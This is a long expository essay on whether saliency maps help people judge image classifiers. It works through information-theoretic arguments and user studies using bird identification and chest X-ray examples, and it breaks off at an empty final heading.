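$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

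A fixed procedure computes the explanation from the X-ray and the prediction. The ideal agent could run that procedure herself, so she learns nothing new from its output. Economists call such an output a garbling of the originals, because processing them can lose information about the patient's condition but can't add any. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell guarantees that the originals are at least as useful as the garbling in every decision problem. Even if missing a disease were ten times as harmful, the map would have no value to this agent. The random patches that LIME greys out don't give it value either, because the random draws have nothing to do with the patient.

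For some networks the map is a rearrangement of the model's output in a literal sense. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that many convolutional networks average their last feature maps and compute each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, Grad-CAM is a rescaled version of an older map $M_c$ with the negative values removed, and the full map obeys

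$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(S_c - b_c)$$

Here $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $b_c$ is a constant. Grad-CAM's weights already include the division by $HW$. In a network of this kind, the four weighted sums in the finch example (1.8, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1) would therefore add up to 1.8, the score for "purple finch" minus its constant. The map shows how this total is spread across the photograph, but someone who knows the score already knows how much evidence there is in total.

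The reasoning behind Proposition 1 also applies to the AI's prediction. Like the map, the prediction is a garbling of the X-ray, so the ideal agent has no use for it. Real doctors and birdwatchers, however, often do better with AI advice than without it. Proposition 1 therefore can't show by itself that maps are useless to people, but it does show that a map can only help someone who falls short of the ideal agent in some way.

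### Drawing out what the viewer could have seen

Hullman and colleagues describe two such shortfalls. A "misinformed" agent reads the image imperfectly, so her estimate of the state contains errors. An explanation might help if she can interpret it more easily than the image. A "misoptimizing" agent has accurate beliefs but doesn't always act on them, perhaps because she is short of time. She might compare the features the map highlights with those she would have used, and give the prediction more weight when they match.

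The best case for saliency maps on hard images is when a map leads a doctor to something she had missed, such as a hairline crack. The information about the fracture was already in the X-ray, but the map helps her notice it, and she uses her training to interpret it. This is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' theorem, because a doctor who can recognise a crack has task-specific intuitions.

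The volunteer is less likely to get this help because she has already looked at the finch's head. A highlight there might remind her of a half-forgotten picture in a field guide, but it can't remind her of something she never knew.

Hullman and colleagues call someone in that position an "uninformed" agent. She does not know which features go with which species, or how often the program is right, so she has no grounds for judging the label or the map. To help her, an explanation would have to give information directly about the right answer, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

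Their upper limit on what a map could draw out of the image is the ideal agent's score with the image minus her score without it, $R_X - R_\varnothing$. For a version of the biopsy example in which blood tests supplied the ground truth about heart disease, they calculated a limit of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the agent scores knowing only how common the disease is. That gain is worth having, but it measures everything the X-ray could contribute, not the effect of a map.

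They also estimated how much information about the disease each kind of explanation provides on its own. Showing similar X-rays from other patients provided more information than saliency explanations from LIME or SHAP, a related method that gives each part of the input a share of the prediction. This is probably because a similar X-ray indicates what kind of X-ray is being diagnosed, whereas a map mostly indicates where the model found its evidence.

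To calculate these figures, Hullman and colleagues simplified the data by sorting the images and explanations into groups and letting the agent see only the group. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent who had seen each one once would otherwise just remember the answer. The results therefore rank signals for an ideal reader of those groups, and no doctor looked at a map.

A saliency map can help less when people already use most of what they see. In a house-pricing example, knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material cuts the ideal agent's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the agent already has a person's own estimate of the price, adding those facts cuts the error by only 9 points. By the same logic, a map can help most when the image contains a lot of useful information that the viewer isn't using.

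### Learning what a diffuse map means

A map might also help someone who knows nothing about finches, if the program's maps look different when it is wrong. For example, the program might make more mistakes when the bird's head is blurred, and its maps might also be more diffuse in those cases.

| Photographs | Map | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a sharp head | Tight | 90 | 10 |
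| 100 with a blurred head | Diffuse | 60 | 40 |

An ideal agent sees the blur and knows what it implies, so the map adds nothing for her. But a volunteer who doesn't realise that blur matters knows at best that the program is right 75% of the time. The map could help her distinguish cases where it is right 90% of the time from cases where it is right 60% of the time. This doesn't contradict step 2 of the proof, which shows that the map is independent of the truth given the photograph and the whole model. The volunteer hasn't fully taken in the photograph and knows almost nothing about the model, so a diffuse map can give her new information.

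But she can't tell from the maps which kind goes with errors. A diffuse map might mean that the program found nothing definite, or that it sensibly used the whole bird instead of one patch. To find out, she needs past cases in which she saw the map and later learned the true answer, perhaps from an expert or a second photograph. Practice without answers isn't enough. Chen and colleagues conclude that a person who sees many cases over time can improve her understanding of the model by watching its predictions, but that without intuitions she can't learn more about the truth than the model offers.

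She would also need many answers. Suppose she checks ten photographs with tight maps and ten with diffuse ones. With the accuracies in the table, there is about an 8% chance that she finds no more errors among the diffuse maps than among the tight ones. If the accuracies were 80% and 70%, that chance would be about 40%. Many careful viewers would then see no difference, or wrongly conclude that diffuse maps go with fewer errors.

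Anyone who has those past cases could also have software count how often the program was right when the map was diffuse, and display "right in 60% of cases like this" beside the next diffuse map. It would include every case, and could also take the blur and the class score into account. Chen and colleagues suggest something similar, which is to tell people, alongside the highlighted word "Chicago", that the model is 90% accurate when that word is important. Such a number comes from comparing the model's past answers with the correct ones, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it.

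A figure for how often a model is right has to come from checked cases, not from the class probability that the model already produces. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) explains that this probability tends to be high even for errors, because it is by definition the largest of the softmax outputs.

Even a reliable warning may not change what the volunteer should do. If she has no view of her own and there are two possible species, a program that is right 60% of the time is still more accurate than a coin toss. She should accept the label whether the map is tight or diffuse, and her total stays at 150 out of 200. The warning becomes useful if she can leave the record blank, send the photograph to an expert, or rely on an independent view of her own. For example, if she heard the blurred birds sing and could identify 70 of them correctly, using her own answers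 for all the blurred photographs would raise her total to 160.

In one case, she could gain without knowing anything about birds. If the program were right on only 40 of the 100 blurred photographs, she could answer with the other species each time and get 60 right. Chen and colleagues exclude this case in step 3 by assuming that the label is the model's best answer. That assumption might fail for a real program, for example after a move to a region with different birds. But once someone has checked enough cases to reveal the problem, the developer can have the software reverse its labels on blurred photographs, so a person doesn't need to watch for diffuse maps.

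### Whether maps carry such a warning

All of this assumes that a program's maps look different when it is wrong. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) compares average maps for correct and incorrect predictions. The two averages differed obviously on artificial images, but no such pattern was obvious on real datasets, including chest X-rays. Averages can hide differences between individual maps, so a map could still offer some cue that the program is wrong.

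In a much larger 2026 test, Chapagai and colleagues trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from one American hospital. They then examined 303,768 decisions per model on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false, depending on the model and site, so a usable warning of errors would have been valuable.

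They measured how good a map looked by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, calculated as the share of the highlighting inside the chest area divided by the share of the image that the area covers. They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by how far its score exceeded the threshold for reporting the finding. For the convolutional network, the two measures separated correct from false reports as follows, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

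| Site | Concentration of the map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

For the transformer, the map measure was between 0.52 and 0.54 everywhere. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that when a model confidently reports a disease that isn't there, it has found strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does when the model is right.

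The change between hospitals matters most for anyone hoping to learn from feedback. Among reports made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. When the researchers fitted an error detector at the training hospital and used it in Hanoi, adding the map measure made the convolutional network's detector worse by 0.023 on the same scale. They attribute much of the reversal to the mix of diseases, since some findings have more concentrated maps than others and some are more often false. A doctor who had learned what a concentrated map means at one hospital could easily misread such maps at another.

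Refitting the detector with checked cases from the local hospital didn't make the map useful for findings the models had reported. It did help with diseases the models had missed, raising detection by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the comparisons at Stanford and Hanoi. So maps can give some warning of an error, but in this study people would have needed checked cases from their own hospital to use it. The researchers didn't test doctors, and they looked at only one property of the map. They suggest that other properties, such as disagreement between saliency methods, might behave differently.

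Other engineers have software read the saliency map instead of a person, which can work if the map carries any information about whether the model is right. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) describes training a second program to predict from features of saliency maps whether an image-outlining model is right. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) discusses ThirdEye, which turns a driving system's heatmaps into a score for how suspicious the current situation is. The paper cautions that such scores are only a proxy for the system's true uncertainty.

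### What the argument rules out

The theorems and Proposition 1 show that a map can't add evidence about the bird's species beyond what was already in the photograph or the program. So a viewer who knows nothing about birds and has no record of which past maps accompanied correct answers has no basis for finding one map more reassuring than another.

The formal results don't rule out that a map could help a viewer who has failed to apply something she knows, or who can learn a warning sign from checked cases. A map can also raise accuracy among people with no relevant knowledge, because the results concern only the best a person could do. If people follow a good program too seldom, a map can help by persuading them to accept more of the program's labels.

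The same map can also lead someone to reject a label that is probably right. Suppose a volunteer has no view of her own and the program is right about 75% of finches. If she rejects a label because its map looks odd, and odd-looking maps are no more common when the program is wrong, her chance of being right falls from 75% to 25%.

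## How viewers judge the AI from its map

The volunteer who can't name the finch may still try to judge the program's label by which areas the map highlights. Fok and Weld expect this to fail in most cases. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify an answer, that is, determine whether it is right with less effort or knowledge than they would need to find the answer themselves.

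### Checking an answer without finding it

They draw a comparison with certificates in computer science. Suppose you have to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. Finding a valid colouring of a large network may take an impractical amount of time, because the number of possible colourings grows exponentially with the number of dots. But a finished colouring serves as a certificate, which anyone can check by looking at each connection once, without trusting whoever produced it or knowing how they did it. A path drawn through a maze can be checked in the same way.

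A certificate may work in only one direction. A valid colouring proves that a solution exists, but a faulty one doesn't prove that there is none.

For a single decision, Fok and Weld think verification matters more than faithfulness. The colouring would pass the check even if the program had found it by a different method from the one it describes. But a list of a large model's weights could be perfectly faithful without helping anyone check an answer.

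For some questions, highlighting can be enough to verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld imagine a program that gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, so the reader doesn't need to check further. They contrast this with a program that labels a film review "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real evidence, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the rest to check the label.

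A doctor who looks under the highlight and recognises a hairline crack is close to the Einstein case. The volunteer is worse off than the reader of the film review, because studying the rest of the photograph won't help her. According to psychological research that Fok and Weld draw on, a group member who has the right answer can persuade the others only if, among other things, the others know enough to recognise a correct solution. The volunteer doesn't know enough about finches to recognise one.

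To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification and the pair didn't achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the person and the AI alone. Two of these 21 used saliency maps on photographs. In five others, the explanation allowed verification and the pair achieved complementary performance. In the remaining three, the pair achieved it although the explanation didn't allow verification. These three involved judging the sentiment of texts, solving logic questions, and classifying images with the help of similar training images. Fok and Weld reply that people achieved this with only the AI's answer and its confidence, so it isn't clear that the explanations contributed anything.

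The pattern is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They put some written rationales in each category, so format alone didn't determine the classification. An explanation can also improve on advice alone without producing complementary performance. Fok and Weld call the idea a conjecture, which seems right. A stronger test would have people classify the explanations before seeing any results.

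### What a misplaced highlight is worth

A saliency map makes it easy to check whether the highlighted area is relevant. If a program reports lung cancer in a CT scan but highlights a blemish outside the lung, the doctor has reason to doubt the result. Fok and Weld give this example but expect such warnings to help only rarely. The AI can still be wrong when its map highlights a relevant area, and a viewer may reject a correct answer because the map highlights an irrelevant one. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to work out the answer from scratch.

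How much the check is worth depends on how often each of these things happens. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the AI is wrong once the viewer has seen a misplaced map:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misplaced})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{misplaced})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{misplaced} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{misplaced} \mid \text{right})}$$

Suppose an AI errs on 200 of 1,000 cases, and its maps look misplaced on 30% of the errors and 5% of the correct answers. Misplaced-looking maps would then accompany 60 errors and 40 correct answers, so an answer with such a map has a 60% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% for all answers. If maps looked misplaced on only 6% of the errors, they would accompany 12 errors and 40 correct answers, and the chance of error would rise from 20% to just 23%.

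| | Rates of 30% and 5% | Rates of 6% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with a misplaced map | 60 of 200 | 12 of 200 |
| Correct answers with a misplaced map | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance of error if the map looks misplaced | 60% | 23% |
| Chance of error if the map looks fine | 16% | 20% |

Suppose an AI labels 800 of 1,000 bird photos correctly, and its map is misplaced for 30% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. If there are only two possible species, a volunteer who rejects every label with a misplaced map corrects 60 errors and spoils 40 right answers, so her total rises from 800 to 820. The other 140 errors remain because their maps look fine. If the map is misplaced for only 6% of the wrong labels, she corrects 12 errors and still spoils 40 right answers, so her total falls to 772. In both cases she sees a glow on the feeder instead of the bird, so she can't tell from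 the map whether rejecting these labels will raise or lower her total.

This program is right four times as often as it is wrong, so rejecting labels with misplaced maps helps only if such maps are more than four times as common among errors as among correct answers. For a program that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as common. A more accurate program therefore requires a stronger warning before someone without an independent view should overrule it. A weaker warning could still be a good reason to ask an expert.

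### When the classes look alike

Similar classes are likely to produce figures close to the 6% and 5%. A good program probably has to use the head to recognise a purple finch. If it mistakes a house finch for a purple finch, it has probably used the head again but misread the stripe, so both maps highlight the same area.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) supports this reasoning, although it tested people's understanding of the AI and not their decisions about images. In each of three rounds, 1,150 online participants studied five images with the labels a model had given them, then predicted its labels for seven new images. Some participants also saw a saliency map with each image they studied, but nobody saw maps during the tests. The researchers scored six map methods by dividing participants' accuracy with the maps by accuracy without maps,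 so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Task | Scores of the six methods | Methods clearly better than no map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | Grad-CAM, occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 0.90 to 1.00 | None |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.)

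The husky and wolf model relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and a map can show that very well. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the model's labels, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to the limit described earlier, that a map shows where the model's evidence is in the image but not what that evidence is.

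They checked this by using software to measure how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked. The more similar these parts were, the less the maps helped. This evidence is limited because the comparison covers only three pairs of classes, and any other difference between the fox task and the rest could also explain the result. But neither of the obvious alternatives, the maps' faithfulness and their visual complexity, explained why the maps failed on the foxes.

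For the leaf task, Colin and colleagues chose two families that people can't tell apart by shape, and their participants were not botanists. Saliency maps still helped, probably because they drew attention to details such as veins and edges that people could see once they knew where to look. If a model like this is accurate, people who learn to predict its labels also learn to identify the leaves. So a saliency map can help lay people with a hard task, as long as the difference is visible in the highlighted area.

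Even the wolf example doesn't show that maps help people judge whether an individual answer is correct. When a map highlights snow, the model may still have labelled the wolf correctly, though for a bad reason.

### When the AI misses something

The relevance check works only if the map highlights something, and a program that has missed a fracture may highlight nothing. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues observe that maps for missed objects usually highlight very little. These maps show only evidence the model responded to, whereas a person can also point to where something ought to be. A nearly empty map therefore looks much the same whether the wrist is healthy or the program has missed a fracture.

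In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can learn to predict such misses. They showed 68 young adults driving scenes and asked them which vehicles a detection program would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. Everyone then saw the program's hits, misses and false alarms marked with boxes of different colours in a training session, where half could also switch to a saliency map.

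After training, people were better at predicting the program's false alarms but not at predicting which vehicles it would miss. The maps made no detectable difference to either result. Eye tracking suggests this is because they mostly highlighted places people were already looking at, just as the volunteer's map highlights the finch's head. People looked at similar places with or without maps, and covering those places lowered the program's confidence about as much as covering the areas the maps highlighted.

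Software can also draw a map for a finding that the program did not report. In the 2026 X-ray study described earlier, such maps slightly helped an error detector catch missed diseases. But that detector was software trained on checked cases, and the people in Qi and colleagues' experiment saw no maps for missed vehicles.

### Predicting the AI's errors

If saliency maps help people recognise unreliable answers, people who have studied them should be good at predicting when an AI will fail. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether an AI would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs that the AI had already processed, half of them correctly. Half the participants saw saliency maps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

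People who saw maps correctly predicted the AI's success or failure 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 14 photographs, so predicting failure every time would have scored 57%, only about 4 points below the group that saw maps.

People were much better at predicting the AI's result on photographs it got right than on those it got wrong. Across all the groups, participants predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. Guessing would give 50%. They did worse than guessing on errors because they expected the AI to succeed more often than it did. They predicted success for about two thirds of the photographs, and it succeeded on 43%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design wasn't suited to comparing the types of error.

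The maps changed what people paid attention to. When people were asked which features the AI responded to, 84% of the features named by those with maps were things a map could mark, such as legs or outlines, compared with 55% for those without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colour. The researchers worry that a map may draw attention away from poor contrast or lighting, which can also cause errors.

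*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) attributes people's high expectations of an AI to belief projection, the assumption that the AI will find easy what they find easy and will give the answer they would give. In the experiment, 631 people saw photographs with two possible labels and predicted which one a classifier had chosen. For example, the classifier had labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", but someone who sees a barn and projects her own belief will predict "barn".

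The results fit this account. People were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers, and worse at predicting its errors, when they were familiar with the two categories. Saliency maps weakened both effects. In the barn picture, for example, the map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building, which could suggest to a viewer that the classifier processed the picture differently than she did. Overall, people with maps predicted more of the classifier's errors but fewer of its correct answers.

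This suggests that the maps can correct a real mistake, but one that people make when they already know the answer. The volunteer has no belief about the finch to project onto the AI, and Yang and colleagues conclude that maps are best at exposing errors in familiar categories.

### More agreement without better judgment

In the earlier example of 100 images, following the AI more often was enough to raise accuracy. Signal detection theory separates that kind of change from a better ability to tell right advice from wrong. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the viewer some impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary, but right advice makes a better impression on average. The viewer accepts any advice that makes an impression above her cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations:

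$$d' = z(\text{right advice accepted}) - z(\text{wrong advice accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose, in a task with two possible answers, adding a map changes how often people accept the AI's answers as follows.

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 70% |
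| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 | 1.04 − 0.52 = 0.51 |
| Accuracy if the AI is right in 80% of cases | 66% | 74% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right in 50% of cases | 60% | 57.5% |

The viewer's sensitivity stays at about 0.5, but the map lowers her cut-off for accepting advice, so she accepts more of it, both right and wrong. With a good AI, this raises her accuracy by 8 points, which could easily look like evidence that the map helped her judge the advice. The same change lowers her accuracy when the AI is poor. A sensitivity of 0.5 is also low. If she compared a right piece of advice with a wrong one, the right one would seem sounder to her only about 64% of the time.

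The same calculation changes how to interpret the main result of Yang and colleagues. They compared people who saw saliency maps and helpful example images with people who saw neither. The explanations raised correct predictions of the classifier's label from 49.8% to 55.0%. Choosing the true label can be treated as expecting the classifier to be right. People without explanations chose the true label for 85% of the photographs the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.60. With explanations, the figures were 79% and 56%, a sensitivity of about 0.65. The explanations made people expect more errors, but hardly improved their ability to tell which photographs the classifier would get wrong.

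Suspicion helped because the experiment contained twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If the same percentages held for a classifier that was right 80% of the time, people with explanations would correctly predict about 72% of its labels, and people without them about 75%.

Yang and colleagues' regression figures imply that the maps separately lowered the odds of choosing the true label by about 43% when the classifier was right and about 35% when it was wrong. The maps seem to have increased doubt in general, slightly more where it was unjustified. These calculations are rough and use group results, so individuals may have differed, but the figures give little reason to think that maps helped people separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

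The maps made people more doubtful in this experiment, whereas the map in the made-up example made them more accepting. Either shift can raise accuracy, depending on how often the AI is right and how much people trusted it to begin with. Qi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using $d'$ to measure how well people could distinguish vehicles the program would detect from those it would miss.

### Poor maps and wrong explanations

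People react to how sensible a map looks. Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023, *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*) produced good and bad heatmaps without distorting any of them. They trained some models on photographs with the backgrounds removed and others with the backgrounds left in, which led the latter to use marginal details. One group of participants rated how interpretable the maps were, and the researchers kept those with the highest and lowest ratings. They then measured how much 209 other people trusted the AI when using it to screen body shapes for obesity, which was easy, or faces for drowsiness, which was harder.

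In the harder task, simply showing heatmaps lowered trust, but trust was higher when the maps were more interpretable. In a later visual search experiment, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada similarly found that interpretable heatmaps raised trust when the search was complex, and that showing only the AI's result raised it when the search was simple.

Viewers seem to pay more attention to a map's quality when they find the task hard. That would be sensible if the AI's answers were better when its maps looked better. But higher trust doesn't show that people accepted the right advice. Participants in the first study's rating experiment also judged the images more accurately than the AI did, even the drowsy faces, so they didn't need the AI to answer.

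Other researchers have tested plainly wrong explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in a study Morrison co-led, examine the question in more detail. The Morrison and Spitzer studies share a task and some authors, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

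In the 2025 study, 83 people with good knowledge of birds and 53 with less each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with AI advice. The explanations were either sentences about the bird's features or three example photographs, not saliency maps. A correct set of examples showed only the species the AI had named, while an incorrect set included other species. Each person saw three birds in each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice with a correct or incorrect explanation.

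The quality of the explanation therefore carried no information about whether the advice was correct (the fraction in Bayes' rule was exactly 1), but people used it anyway. When experts had first identified the species correctly and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their answer in 57% of cases if the example photographs were inconsistent with the advice, but in only 29% if they saw three photographs that matched it. When the AI was right, matching examples helped experts by making them more likely to follow its advice.

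The quality of the explanation made little difference to how often non-experts resisted wrong advice, but it mattered more when the AI was right. With example photographs, they switched to the AI's correct answer 26 percentage points more often when the examples matched than when they didn't. With written explanations, the difference was only 3 points. Another passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern for non-experts, so this result needs some caution. Non-experts' final accuracy with example photographs was 49% when the explanations were correct and 37% when they were not, while the AI alone was right on half the birds.

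A saliency map might be more or less persuasive than three matching photographs, but its viewers face the same risk. An explanation that fits the AI's advice makes the advice more convincing, and wrong advice can also have an explanation that fits.

Real maps are often only partly right. To find out how much partial errors matter, Baer and colleagues built a task with a known correct explanation. They showed 200 people line graphs, each containing a peak or a valley that determined which of two classes a simulated AI chose. Other bumps of about the same size made this feature hard to find, but a heatmap marked its location. The researchers varied the heatmap's horizontal position so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch covered the right place. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's choice for 20 more without feedback.

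| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with the 70% and 55% maps than with the perfect (100%) ones, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between the 85% and 100% maps was inconclusive. A modest error in a map may therefore do little harm, but a larger one can make the map almost useless.

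Even with perfect maps, which marked the right place every time, and 20 rounds of feedback, many people still performed at about the level of guessing. The heatmap showed where to look, but people had to notice for themselves whether the line there went up or down. Colin and colleagues describe this gap between "where" and "what", and in this task the "what" was about as simple as it could be. People's ratings of the explanations were also no substitute for testing their performance, because the two matched only when the maps were perfect, and in ordinary use a viewer doesn't know whether they are.

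The task is a limited guide to photographs because it used line graphs, gave participants no AI advice to accept or reject, and left them no background knowledge to draw on. A birdwatcher, by contrast, can notice that the glow is on a branch and mentally move it to the bird. But the experiment is still relevant to the volunteer, who may also lack the knowledge to tell which part of the bird the glow should have marked.

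### Highlights when there is no right answer

For some visual decisions, viewers set their own standard, such as how badly damaged something must be before they throw it away. In *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?*, Müller and Knoll asked whether a heatmap can move that standard. Participants looked at faulty chocolate bars, decided whether to keep or discard each one, and rated how serious the fault was. In half the trials, a heatmap marked the areas that had led an AI to judge the bar faulty.

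Averaged over all the images, the maps had no effect on how many bars people discarded. But with a map, people discarded more bars with large but inconspicuous faults, and fewer with small but eye-catching ones.

Sensitivity can't show whether these changes were improvements, because nobody can say which bars people should have discarded. The researchers found that the maps changed decisions only when people relied entirely on the heatmap and did not look at the original photograph.

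## The overall record of user studies, and lay people on hard images

Evidence on whether saliency maps help is mixed, both in the experiments described so far and in the wider literature. Müller's review covers 68 user studies that appeared between 2016 and 2024, 47 of which compared maps with a condition without maps. Of these, 55.3% reported some benefit, 29.8% some disadvantage and 70.2% some null effect (no detectable difference).

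The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report a benefit, a cost and a null effect. For example, a study that found maps helped people with easy photographs, made no difference with hard ones and slowed everybody down would count once in each group. Of the 47 studies, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a cost and 33 a null effect, for a total of 73 entries.

The percentages don't measure the size of the effects either. A gain of one point in a single condition counts as much as a gain of 20 points in every condition. A null effect may mean that the maps did nothing, or that the study had too few participants to detect an effect. Only 36 of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance. In about half of the publications, the user study was an add-on to a new technical method, whose inventors presumably hoped for a benefit. Müller warns against overinterpreting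 the totals.

Few of the studies resemble the volunteer's situation. About 69% of the 68 studies used images that lay people can classify easily. Only 12 used classes that look very similar, such as related bird species, and 8 used images that experts normally interpret.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

The review also found that in AI-focused tasks, where people judge the model, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong. In image-focused tasks, where people decide something about the image, maps helped only when the AI was right.

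Müller attributes this to people needing different things from the map in each task. People judging the model need to notice when it does something odd, such as using a caption instead of the object. People classifying the image need to find the relevant evidence, and the map is more likely to lead them to it if the AI used that evidence correctly.

The volunteer hoped for nearly the opposite. If a map helps only when "purple finch" is the right label, it can reduce under-reliance, but it won't help her catch the program's mistakes.

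Only five studies support the image-focused half of the pattern, though: one of doctors and four in which people learned to tell similar classes apart. In two of those four, including the leaf experiment by Colin and colleagues, people predicted the AI's labels, so the review's table lists those two studies as AI-focused. The pattern is a reasonable hypothesis, but there is too little evidence to treat it as a law.

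The review also found several studies in which maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one study, people with maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones, the opposite of what they should do.

### Choosing the comparison

Whether a map seems to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. Random guessing is the easiest baseline to beat, and *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used it in experiments with nearly 1,000 participants. *HIVE* tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations: BagNet, which also produces heatmaps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the image to patches of training photographs. The researchers chose similar bird species and hid the class names so that participants would use the explanations instead of their own knowledge. They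 also tested the two heatmap methods on everyday objects.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

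The 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how many explanations for correct predictions people found convincing. If it had been 95%, they would have been fairly good at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. The task with four options tests this ability more directly, and people did poorly on it.

Although 40% is better than guessing, Müller points out that it would be misleading for a reviewer to count this as a benefit, because the class names were hidden and only the explanations distinguished the four options. The result suggests that the explanations gave people some clue to the right answer, but not that a heatmap would help the volunteer, who can already see the label "purple finch".

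Comparing people who have an AI and a map with people who have neither causes a different problem, because the map gets credit for what the AI's answer contributed. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) separates the map's effect from that of the AI's answer in an experiment where 1,058 online participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. The images are familiar, but the task is hard because few people can work out an exact age from signs such as wrinkles.

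The researchers randomly assigned participants to different displays. Those who saw a map always saw it with the same AI's guess, but the quality of the map varied:

- The good maps came from the AI itself, through Integrated Gradients, and mostly highlighted the area around the eyes and lines on the face.
- The misleading maps came from a second model. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness depended on the person's age, so its maps often highlighted the background.
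- The random maps had nothing to do with any model and highlighted areas near the edge of the photograph, away from the face.

| What participants saw | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Face only | 10.0 |
| Face and AI's guess | 8.4 |
| Face, AI's guess and good map | 8.0 |
| Face, AI's guess and misleading map | 8.5 |
| Face, AI's guess and random map | 8.7 |

The AI alone was off by 8.5 years on average. Of the 2-year improvement in people's guesses between the first and third rows, 1.6 years came from the AI's guess, and the 0.4 left for the map could easily be due to chance. Comparing only those two rows would not have separated the two effects. Another group, which saw no map but was introduced to the AI as a teammate called Pat, with a picture, did just as well as the people with good maps.

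The differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant either. The quality of the map had no significant effect on trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the AI's. Some participants noticed poor highlighting, which one described as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Yet people rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 on average for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the good ones.

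The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in error, so the maps probably had no large effect on accuracy, though they could have had a smaller one. The results for trust are less certain, because random maps could have moved people's guesses up to about 1.5 years further from the AI's.

### Beating both the person and the AI

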